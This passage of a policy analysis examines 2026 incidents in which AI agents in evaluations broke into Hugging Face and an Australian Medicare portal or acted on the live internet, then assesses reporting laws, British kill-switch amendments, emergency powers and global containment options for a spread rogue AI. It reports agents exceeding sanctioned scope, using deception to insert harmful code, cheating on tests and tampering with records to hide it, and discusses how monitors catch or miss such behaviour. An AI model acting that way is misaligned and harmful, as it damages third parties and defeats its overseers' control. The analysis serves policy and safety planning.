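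Even then, the news moved slowly within the government. Services Australia read the email on 11 September and told the national cyber security agency on the 15th. The minister heard that week and the prime minister's office at the weekend, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email and 96 days after the intrusion. The officials who opened the email apparently had no rule requiring them to treat an AI agent inside a government system as urgent.

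The third case had the shortest chain, because a government body was running the agents itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with several models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it.

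That hour is encouraging, but it covers only the response. The institute's technical paper, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), dates the activity from 25 to 28 July, so some of it may have gone unnoticed for three days. General network monitoring caught it, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. In the most serious sequence, an agent used deception to try to get harmful code into a public software project, but the volunteer who maintained the project rejected the code.

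| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | AISI tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised activity began | 11 July | 18 June | 25 July |
| Someone noticed it | by 16 July (victim) | mid-August (OpenAI) | 28 July (AISI) |
| Operator recognised its own agents | 20 July | mid-August | 28 July |
| A government body knew | by 16 July | 10 September | 28 July |
| Days until a government body knew | 5 at most | 84 | about 3 |

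People regained control in all three cases. Hugging Face closed the flaws, removed the intruder and rebuilt the affected machines. According to Schneier's post, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with the exercises they were trying to solve. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down everything running on the family of models involved, but it then found one more version still in use and stopped it on 29 July. In the Australian case, OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records. The British institute knows of no real-world harm from its case.

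None of these was an irreversible loss of control, and they were probably deviations on Stix and colleagues' scale. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* lists similar incidents at other developers. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and Meta had a comparable case. The article also cites the International AI Safety Report's judgement that current systems are not capable enough to cause a loss of control, but that report came out before the summer.

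### How alarmed should officials have been?

The Hugging Face attack fits two different levels of the warning scale by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. The agents were in a controlled evaluation, which suggests Level 1. But they also showed at least three of the seven indicators in a single case, which by that count puts it at Level 4. They acquired resources without permission, they pursued the answers instead of the skill the test was meant to measure, and OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to tamper with records to hide their cheating.

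The scale is based on the assumption that a test has no effects outside the test. A better rule would grade an incident by what the system reached, so that a break-in at another company counts as a real event wherever it began. Officials following this rule would still not have caught the problem until 11 July. To catch it in June, they would have had to treat an internal alert with no outside victim as a possible emergency.

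That has a drawback, because most such alerts are false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer runs a million agent sessions a year, of which ten are dangerous. A monitor that catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest would raise about 1,010 alerts, only ten of them real. A duty officer who dismissed every alert would be right 99 times out of 100, which makes the advice of 27 June easier to understand. If developers passed all these alerts to a government, its staff would soon learn to ignore them too.

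OpenAI now plans to grade such behaviour by severity and to decide in advance who can pause an evaluation. This could fix the greatest weakness seen over the summer. But OpenAI will set its own thresholds, and other developers may choose different ones.

### What the reporting laws would have changed

Apollo Research noted in late 2025 that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic had begun to write loss of control into legal texts. Three of these texts set deadlines for reporting incidents, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January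 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. After learning that its model was involved, a signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, for instance to health or property.

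All of these deadlines run from when the developer learns of an incident, so the rules can shorten only the time it then takes to report it. The table applies each deadline to the two OpenAI cases, on the generous assumption that the rule covered them. It counts from 15 August for the Medicare case and from the alert of 27 June for the Hugging Face case.

| Rule | Medicare: government told by | Days after the intrusion | Hugging Face: government told by |
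|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 18 August | 61 | 30 June |
| EU code, 5 days for a cyber breach | 20 August | 63 | 2 July |
| California, 15 days | 30 August | 73 | 12 July |
| What actually happened | 10 September | 84 | attack on 11–13 July |

In the Medicare case, the strictest rule would have saved 23 of the 84 days, while better detection could have saved up to 58. In the Hugging Face case, two of the three deadlines would have expired more than a week before the attack, but only if the June alert counted as an incident. If the clock started on 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, its public announcement a day later met every deadline but still came a week after the attack had ended.

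The June alert would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53, which includes loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The tampering that OpenAI later found might qualify. But the law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the developer is the first to judge whether that risk has increased.

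A US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, goes to the other extreme by defining loss of control very broadly. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise it, the definition includes any case in which a system acts against instructions, works outside its intended scope or subverts oversight. The Hugging Face attack fits this definition, but so does the coding system that deleted a database against its user's orders. A duty to report every such case would bring back the problem of false alarms.

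It also matters who receives the report. A developer covered by SB 53 reports to California, and a signatory of the EU code reports to European authorities. Neither rule would have required OpenAI to tell Australia, whose systems its agent had entered. The Australian government would have depended on officials elsewhere to pass the report on.

Even a perfect report may arrive too late to stop an attack. According to OpenAI's chronology, the agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face production machine early on 11 July and were running their own commands on such machines less than 12 hours later. By about 44 hours, they had copied private source code. SB 53's 24-hour reporting deadline would have expired when the agents were already well inside Hugging Face's systems, and New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired after the attack was over. Reporting after the event can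 warn other targets and improve the next response, but during a fast incident the government needs either an earlier signal or a defence that works without its involvement.

### What reporting cannot catch

Much of the danger arises inside the developer, where outsiders cannot see it. OpenAI describes the model that drove the Hugging Face attack as an internal prototype it never meant to release. The model was running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. When the company later applied its product monitoring to some of the same runs, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. The world learned of the problem when it did because the agents broke into another company, and if they had stayed within OpenAI's network, there would have been no victim to report it.

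SB 53 partly covers internal use by requiring large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks it poses, normally every three months. These summaries could show officials that a company was taking greater risks, but the reporting is far too slow to warn them of a particular escape. It also relies on the company's understanding of its own systems, which was poor in June.

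The resident inspectors that Wasil and colleagues proposed would be quicker. An inspector with access to the alerts might have asked on 27 June why agents in a test were probing the internal network, and could have told the government the same day. But OpenAI's own responders had the same evidence and knew the system far better. The inspector's advantage would be having no stake in finishing the evaluation, and perhaps having seen similar alerts at other companies.

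OpenAI and AISI had another advantage that may not last. According to OpenAI, the models wrote very openly about their attempts at deception in their chains of thought, the working notes they produce before acting, so investigators could search old runs for evidence of deception. A system that concealed its reasoning would be much harder to catch, even afterwards. According to Eurasia Review, a May 2026 AISI study based on interviews with 25 experts concluded that today's oversight "rests on foundations that are likely to erode" unless someone intervenes.

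A government may also fail to notice a loss of control at a foreign developer. A national reporting law works when the authorities can fine the company or question its staff. Australia at least dealt with an American firm that was willing to apologise and had Australian customers to lose. A secretive military project would not cooperate, and neither would someone running a modified open model on rented computers. In these cases a government depends on its intelligence agencies, reports from victims, and whatever other states choose to share, for instance through the incident channel the United States and China announced in September 2026.

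Reporting also misses gradual loss of control, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think is more likely than sudden loss. They give the example of an AI system that distributes humanitarian aid and learns to favour fast deliveries, so that people in hard-to-reach places get less and less aid. Each delivery looks normal, and in a country with weak monitoring the pattern could last for years.

To catch this, officials would have to track trends over time, such as how often staff overrule an AI system or whether an agency can still do its work for a week without one, much as they already track unemployment and disease. But someone would have to decide how much dependence is too much, and by the time the figures were alarming, the people deciding might be relying on the same systems for advice.

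## Can a government shut down dangerous AI systems on its own territory?

A warning is useful only if the government can act on it. This should be easiest when the system runs in a domestic data centre whose operator obeys the law. Even then, a shutdown has three requirements, and a country can meet one without the others: ministers need legal authority to order it, someone needs a working technical means of carrying it out, and whoever holds the authority has to use it before the damage is done.

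### The British proposal

Britain has no AI-specific legislation. Official guidance to regulators describes it as "vital to be able to intervene" in an AI system's operations, however safe the system is, according to the House of Lords Library. But guidance does not give ministers the power to do so. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that ministers lacked the powers they would need in an AI emergency. The closest existing power is in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary regulations when a grave emergency is under way or imminent and existing law may not be enough. Ministers would have to draft those regulations during the crisis, and any shutdown equipment they relied on would have to be installed already.

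Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tried to fill the gap with an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which extends Britain's cybersecurity rules to data centres. ControlAI campaigned for the amendment, and 11 other MPs from several parties supported it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The wording in the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would have allowed the government to create a shutdown power later, through regulations, but would not have created one directly.

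The Secretary of State, the responsible minister, could order the shutdown of a whole data centre or of an AI system that the centre "used or deployed". The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of a relevant network, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The power would apply whether the AI acted by itself or on a person's instructions.

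Much of the amendment is about preparation. It would require data-centre operators to install the equipment needed to comply, provide secure channels for the minister to contact them, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could not restart until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. Failing to meet these duties would be an offence, and if the minister suspected an offence, officials could close the premises or turn the systems off themselves.

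The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order and try to arrange a debate in each House. Computer Weekly reported that operators would get as much notice as possible, but the amendment requires written notice only after officials have acted. That notice, and the right to seek compensation in the High Court, apply when officials step in over a suspected offence. The amendment does not expressly give a right to seek compensation to operators that obey a shutdown order at once, which seems unfair to them.

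The amendment's trigger is narrower than some supporters suggested. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said the amendment would also help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. But it defines "used or deployed" as made available to a substantial number of people in the country or to providers of essential services. A system that a developer kept for its own research, like the model behind the Hugging Face attack, would not qualify.

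Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron tabled a revised version in the House of Lords that closes part of this gap, according to the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Any AI system "operating from data centres" could trigger the powers, which could include an internal prototype. However, the minister would have to shut down the whole data centre to stop a prototype, because the power over individual systems still covers only those in wide use. The revised version also places duties on both data centres and the companies that provide AI systems, and adds prison sentences of up to two years.

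Both versions require that a compromise has already happened. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* quotes Clement-Jones, who wants to halt a runaway system "before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure". However, under his text a minister could stop an attack from spreading to other networks, but could not act on strong evidence that a first attack was coming.

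### What the government did instead

The government rejected the proposal. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, it said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere. This is a fair point about foreign systems but a weaker reply to an amendment that dealt largely with data centres, since a British order can close a British site whatever happens abroad.

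Ministers responded to the summer's incidents in other ways. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) records that on 12 October the government said it would explore strengthening the bill, and that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were working on how to respond to incidents with autonomous agents. A week later the government tabled an amendment of its own, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a means of learning how AI security incidents occur and preventing repeats. Further regulations and a consultation with industry are to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, is more critical, saying that the clause would let officials inspect and test the products of AI companies anywhere in the world.

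The new clause helps with investigation but may do little during an emergency. Miller, in *Cyber security*, writes that it lets the government gather information after a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent has caused an incident. He also reports that when a minister was asked for an example in the Commons, he said he might have to reply by letter. Miller works for HelmGuard, which monitors AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in stricter rules.

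Another part of the bill may be more useful in a crisis because it lets the Secretary of State direct regulated companies for national-security purposes. A minister could perhaps use this power to make a data centre disconnect an AI system, but without the duties in the rejected amendment, the operator might never have practised doing so. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take it up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Britain was therefore close to having a stronger cybersecurity law, but without a dedicated power to shut down AI.

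### Powers in the EU, the United States and China

The European Union has the clearest power over AI models, but that power applies to their availability on the EU market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model, and require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

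Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission could remove a dangerous model from sale across 27 countries, which no British minister can do. It would be slow to act in an emergency, because it has to gather evidence and deal with the developer before it imposes anything. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a developer could withdraw a model from every European customer and still run it on its own computers.

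American presidents have several broad emergency statutes, none of them written for AI:

- The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close facilities for wire communication, but only in a war or under threat of one. Whether a data centre counts as such a facility is unclear.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, if the threat comes largely from abroad. It fits a Chinese model on American servers much better than an American company's own experiment.
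- The Defense Production Act lets a president put government orders first and allocate materials and facilities. Congress meant it to get things made. Lawyers might argue that a president could stop a model by allocating its computers to other work, but that would be a novel use.

A president who went beyond these laws would face the precedent of 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. State governors may have more freedom to act. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out in October 2026 that many state laws define a disaster to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. A governor who declares a disaster can often suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property.

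Informal pressure may work faster than any of these laws. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence how businesses can manage a growing risk*, a law firm's July 2026 article on the website of NEPIC, an English industry group, says that the American government forced Anthropic to turn off its Mythos and Fable models in June because it feared somebody would weaponise them. British users also lost access without warning, according to the article. The claim rests on that one article, so it needs caution. If it is right, Washington can stop a leading American company's service without a dedicated shutdown law, and British users have no say. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the related argument that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology.

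China has approached the problem through general emergency planning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a paper from November 2025, describes how the authorities are extending the country's four-phase framework of prevention, warning, response and recovery to advanced AI. Concrete measures for prevention and warning were still being developed. The paper suggests borrowing them from frontier developers' safety policies, under which developers test models for dangerous abilities and set out in advance what they will do if they find any.

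A Chinese official probably faces fewer legal obstacles than a British or American one, since Chinese law allows the State Council to restrict communications across a region in a security emergency. But the official would still need some warning and would need to know which computers to switch off.

### What would an order switch off?

An AI service usually runs as identical copies of a model in several data centres, often in several countries. Software sends each request to whichever copy has spare capacity. If one site fails, the software moves that site's work to the others within moments, because cloud companies design their services to survive fires and power cuts.

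Suppose a service runs in five regions of equal size, each at 75% of capacity, and a government orders the one on its territory to close. The other four take over its work and run at about 94%. Users in that country may notice only a slight delay. The order would take legal effect but achieve almost nothing, because the model would still work for everyone, including anyone using it for an attack.

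An order to the company that runs the service can do more, because the company can withdraw the model everywhere at once, but only if it knows where every copy is. OpenAI overlooked one version for six days when it shut down the models behind the Hugging Face attack, although it had built them, controlled the computers they ran on and wanted to stop them. An outside regulator would have known much less. Even if the company carried out the order perfectly, it would miss any copies that the system had already placed on computers the company did not control.

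Small sites are another gap. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the bill covers a data centre if its computing equipment can draw at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own use. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are common in AI work, draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so a site could hold almost 800 such chips without reaching the lower threshold, and a company's private site almost 8,000. If the shutdown duties followed the same thresholds, operators below them would not have to install the shutdown equipment or rehearse. Kidron proposed letting Ofcom, the regulator for data centres under the bill, designate a site of any size if an incident there could seriously affect the country.

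Cutting off a data centre's electricity would not reliably shut it down, because data centres have backup batteries and generators. Someone with access to the site normally has to shut the machines down, and that person needs to know which ones. Operators therefore have the most precise tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations that use AI agents to limit what the agents can access, monitor what they do and keep the ability to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026).

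In a TechRadar column on kill switches, a data executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues that large organisations run thousands of models and agents from many suppliers, and should be able to revoke one agent's passwords and network access without affecting anything else. He is right about ordinary malfunctions. But a capable system working against its operators might have access they did not know about, in which case isolating the whole site would be safer than removing permissions one at a time.

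A shutdown also works only if the system does not prevent it. Another of Kidron's amendments would require developers to demonstrate, before release in Britain, that certain AI products cannot evade human oversight or shutdown, and the AI Security Institute would have to approve each one. This addresses the right problem, but it requires proof that a system lacks an ability, and tests can show only that nobody has found that ability yet.

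### Would anyone give the order in time?

A minister who has the authority and a working switch still has to decide on incomplete evidence. Let *q* be the chance that the emergency is real, *L* the loss that a shutdown would avert, and *C* the cost of the shutdown itself. Ordering it makes sense when *q* × *L* is greater than *C*, in other words when

*q* > *C* / *L*.

The table uses invented costs and supposes that each action would avert a loss of £10 billion.

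| Action | Cost | Worth ordering if the chance of a real emergency exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend one model for an hour | £1 million | 0.01% |
| Isolate one data centre for a day | £50 million | 0.5% |
| Close it for a week | £500 million | 5% |

With the invented monitoring figures used earlier, about 1% of a developer's alerts were real. By these thresholds, a minister who knew only that would suspend the model or isolate the site, but would not close the site for a week. Narrow actions are less certain to work. If suspending the model succeeded only half the time, its threshold would double to 0.02%, which is still far below the others. All the thresholds fall as the possible loss grows, and if the loss were irrecoverable, almost any suspicion would justify an order. Few ministers would reason that way, because the harm from a mistaken shutdown is immediate and public, and they would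 get no credit for preventing a disaster.

Losing computing services can be expensive. Miller recalls that Marks & Spencer, a British retailer, lost about £300 million in profit when a cyberattack stopped its online orders for weeks, and that the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan after another attack closed Jaguar Land Rover's factories for more than a month. Each of those attacks hit a single company, but a large data centre may serve hospitals, banks and government offices at the same time, most of which would have no connection with the AI system that caused the alarm. A false alarm would also make it harder for the government to order another shutdown.

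Organisations sometimes switch off their own systems as a precaution. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took services offline after a cyberattack in late 2026 that probably involved AI tools, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. Benefit payments continued, and there was no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data. The department could decide for itself, and it evidently knew which services it could spare. A minister deciding whether to shut down somebody else's data centre would have neither advantage unless the operator had already worked out which services depended on which systems.

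The secure channels and exercises may be the most valuable part of the rejected amendment. OpenAI's warning to Australia waited overnight in a public inbox. A shutdown order sent the same way might also be delayed or mistaken for a fraud, and an attacker with a convincing forgery could close a data centre without breaking into it. Exercises would show how long an order takes to get from a minister's office to the right machines. If an order took a day, agents as fast as those that attacked Hugging Face would already be well inside the victim's systems when it arrived.

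Shutdown can make up for much of a missing international limit only if every step it depends on is very reliable. In the earlier calculation, which used invented numbers, response had to stop 98% of recoverable cases to match a limit, even with help from hardening. If shutdown were the only response, and it required detection, authority, technical means and a timely decision, all independent of one another, each would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time to reach that 98%.

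### Safeguards that slow a response and safeguards that don't

Governments have misused emergency powers before, or kept them too long. The Cato Institute worries that fear of AI will make such powers seem normal before any emergency occurs. Its main example is the COVID-19 pandemic. After governors had used emergency powers, Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

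Cato recommends setting the rules for emergency declarations in advance. The trigger should be an objective finding, for example from a technical body independent of the company involved. A declaration should lapse unless the legislature approves it within a short period, such as 14 days. Even if approved, it should expire on a fixed date, and each renewal should require new evidence and a new vote. The law should also list the tools available in an AI emergency and leave out the most sweeping ones. Cato says none of this would stop a governor from acting in the first hours.

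That is true of most of the list but doubtful for the trigger. Cato would not accept a developer's internal warning as sufficient without independent scrutiny, yet such a warning may be the earliest evidence anyone has. It took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to establish whose agents were responsible. A power that required a comparable finding could not have been used until the attack was over.

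| Safeguard | Does it delay the first order? |
|---|---|
| Report to the legislature within days | No |
| Lapse without a vote in, say, 14 days | No |
| Fixed expiry, with new evidence for renewal | No |
| Court review and compensation afterwards | No |
| A closed list of permitted tools | Only if the list omits the tool needed |
| Independent finding before the order | Yes, by hours or days |
| Advance notice to the operator, or a court's approval | Yes, unless a judge and experts are on call |

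A legislature could keep the independent finding and avoid most of the delay by requiring it after a shutdown begins instead of before. The minister could order a 48-hour shutdown on reasonable suspicion, and extend it only if outside experts confirmed the danger. This would also reduce the harm from a false alarm, because a mistaken order would expire automatically.

The British amendment was loose by Cato's standards. Parliament would have received a report and perhaps a debate, but no vote, and the amendment set no time limit on shutdown orders. Under Britain's stricter Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. The amendment could have put the same limits on shutdown orders without delaying them.

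## What could be done about a system that has already spread?

An order to shut down an AI system works when officials can find the computers involved and the operators will obey. If the system has copied itself to machines in many countries, officials cannot count on either. Some copies may run in countries whose governments refuse to help, and others on ordinary computers whose owners suspect nothing. Officials would have to stop every copy, because any one left with a network connection could replace the rest. They would also not know exactly which machines were running copies, so they might have to disrupt networks and power supplies that everyone else depends on.

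None of the incidents of summer 2026 went this far. Knowledge of how to respond to such a system comes from a planning framework, some engineering estimates and a simulated crisis.

### Three classes of response

Gruetzemacher's plan for containment starts from five things an AI system needs to keep running: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and electricity. He lists them roughly in order of how much harm people would suffer if the authorities shut them down. Each of his three classes of response goes further down the list than the one before.

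| Class | Reach | Against an adversarial system | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One facility at most | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, AI tools to counter it | Automatic kill switches, limits on the speed of automated decisions, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, parts of networks, robots | Dividing or closing networks, denying the system computers, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, emergency control of computing |
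| 2 | Power and production over wide areas | Shutdown of critical infrastructure despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

Everything that OpenAI and Hugging Face did to end the July 2026 attack belongs in Class 0, as would a minister's order to close one data centre. A system that has got out of one data centre is unlikely to be in only two or three others, so Gruetzemacher expects the response to jump from a single building to large parts of a network. Governments may therefore get plenty of experience with small incidents but none with medium-sized ones.

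He also sorts adversarial systems by how capable they are and how deeply they are embedded in infrastructure. The most promising case for a government is a capable system that has only just escaped and still depends on computers that people can identify. This stage is likely to be short, and afterwards the system may have backups that nobody has found. A swarm of weaker agents can be just as hard to remove because there are too many of them, even though each one is easy to remove.

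In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that officials would most want to cut the power when a system is moderately dangerous and runs on identifiable hardware. Even then, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do so quickly. If the company refused to act, they would realistically have to go through the courts. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on their own backup power. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

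Once a system has been contained, the next step is to neutralise it. After an accident, this may only mean disabling the mechanism through which several systems were coordinating. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting data centres in a limited "safe mode" until engineers have checked them. An adversarial system is much harder to remove, because it may leave dormant copies, and officials could not easily tell whether they had deleted it or it was hiding. The surest remedy would be to leave networks disconnected, or to replace the computers and network equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that any government would go that far unless the damage was already close to existential.

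### Options with global reach

Class 1 measures assume that the system depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a system had spread around the world and threatened people on a large scale.

One option is for the United States to explode nuclear warheads in space, creating a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse that would induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. Vermeer uses a benchmark peak of 50,000 volts per metre, which would induce 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long. But a metal-clad building without windows reduces the field to a tenth of its strength, and large computing facilities may also be well shielded. The only way to find out how much equipment would fail is to set off a pulse.

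A single explosion produces a field above 75% of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

(0.10 × 150 million) / 100,000 = 150 explosions.

The United States would have to space out the nuclear detonations, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate. The electromagnetic pulse could also cripple the power grids and telephone networks that people would need to go on fighting, while a system with shielded machines or good backups might survive. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold.

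He also considered shutting down the global internet, so that copies of the system could no longer spread or coordinate. In principle there are three ways to do this. The companies that run the internet's backbone could withdraw the routes that lead to their networks. The operators of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, could switch it off. Crews could disconnect the exchanges where networks meet and the stations where undersea cables land.

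A single government would struggle to shut down the internet. Most of the companies that run the internet's backbone are probably outside the United States. The directory of internet addresses looks easier to disable, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are based in American territory and the others in allied countries. However, local copies would keep much of the internet working for about a day. There are also more than 1,500 exchanges, by one count, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private fibre would still carry some. A capable AI system might also manage without services that exist largely for human convenience.

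Shutting down the internet would disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control and the industrial controls of critical infrastructure. It would only contain the system, so people would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise the search without the internet.

The remaining option is to release AI tools against the rogue system, and Vermeer describes two. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue system needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue system and delete it. Both are speculative, but he considers them more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, and they would do less damage to everyone else.

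The hunter may lose to an unconstrained opponent if people keep it under tight control, and may become a second rogue system if they don't. However, a government could give it entire data centres, while the rogue system would have to use whatever computers it could break into. Gruetzemacher would save such tools for neutralisation, because they do not immediately cut off anything the rogue system needs. People in the industry seem to have more faith in them. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, an Axios story (Curi, 2026), reports that most cybersecurity professionals see AI as the only answer to the harm that people can do with freely downloadable models.

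Vermeer suggests using AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and the pulse only as a last resort. But these measures could interfere with each other. A hunter AI travels through the same networks as the system it is hunting, so an internet shutdown would leave the hunter unable to move, and a pulse might destroy the data centres that give it its advantage.

He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop a system that has spread worldwide, so preventing such a crisis is essential. This is convincing for the options he studied, but he left out local measures, such as dividing networks or cutting power to particular data centres, which he thinks would probably be better wherever someone can identify the targets. His assessment therefore gives a country little reason to expect that it could stop such a system worldwide on its own, but it does not settle what many countries could achieve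 if each contained the system at home at the same time.

### Four rehearsals of the crisis

In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, participants spent two hours playing the president's top national-security advisers and had to choose among such measures under pressure. Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former American officials, seven of whom had served at senior level, and the rest were analysts.

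The exercise began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks had occurred abroad, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents, which had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories for unknown reasons.

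Players found that their response depended on who had attacked. If it was China, they wanted to mobilise against further Chinese moves, for instance around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. A government would struggle to mobilise against China while asking for its help. Some steps made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

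They also could not establish which machines were the riskiest, or whether anyone could shut down only those, as they had hoped to do. They had no list of infrastructure to disconnect, so they fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors. They could not estimate how their emergency measures would affect society or determine the agents' goals.

Two of the groups could not agree on the role of the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines as a form of civil defence. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis. Two groups also discussed the security and civil rights problems that could arise if manufacturers built shutdown switches into many networked products. An attacker could presumably use such a switch too.

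The players wished that someone had prepared several things in advance:

- a way to shut down selected systems together with the companies that make them, including foreign companies;
- backup systems for finance, food and health care;
- communications that officials could still trust if the agents had got into ordinary networks;
- a back channel to China for discussing a rogue AI.

The new incident channel between Washington and Beijing might become that back channel. The other items would take more than an announcement.

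Many players thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible. Their pessimism partly reflects the script, which let the agents spread worldwide before anyone identified them. The exercise is also not fully independent of the other work described here. Vermeer co-authored it, and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication. The exercise is most useful as evidence of how experienced people decide, particularly how much they want to know before they act.

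### The cost of waiting for certainty

The more harm a measure would do, the surer leaders want to be before they order it. Gruetzemacher accepts this for Class 2, which he would allow only with extremely confident verification and approval at the highest political level. He concedes that such confidence is unlikely to come quickly. By the time it does, the system may have spread too far for the measure to reach.

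The rule used earlier for a shutdown order weighed the chance that the emergency was real (*q*) against the cost of the order as a share of the loss it would avert (*C* / *L*). For a spreading system, the rule must also include the chance that the order will still work (*s*). The order is worth its cost if

*q* × *s* > *C* / *L*.

As evidence accumulates, *q* rises, but *s* falls as the system spreads. The figures below are invented.

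| Day | Chance that the emergency is real (*q*) | Chance that a shutdown would still work (*s*) | *q* × *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 3 | 30% | 70% | 21% |
| 7 | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| 14 | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |

If the shutdown would cause 20% as much loss as it might avert, it is worth ordering on day 3 but not on day 7. Leaders who waited until they were more likely right than wrong would order it too late. By day 14 they would be almost certain, but the order would be nearly useless. At 25%, the shutdown would not be worth ordering on any of these days.

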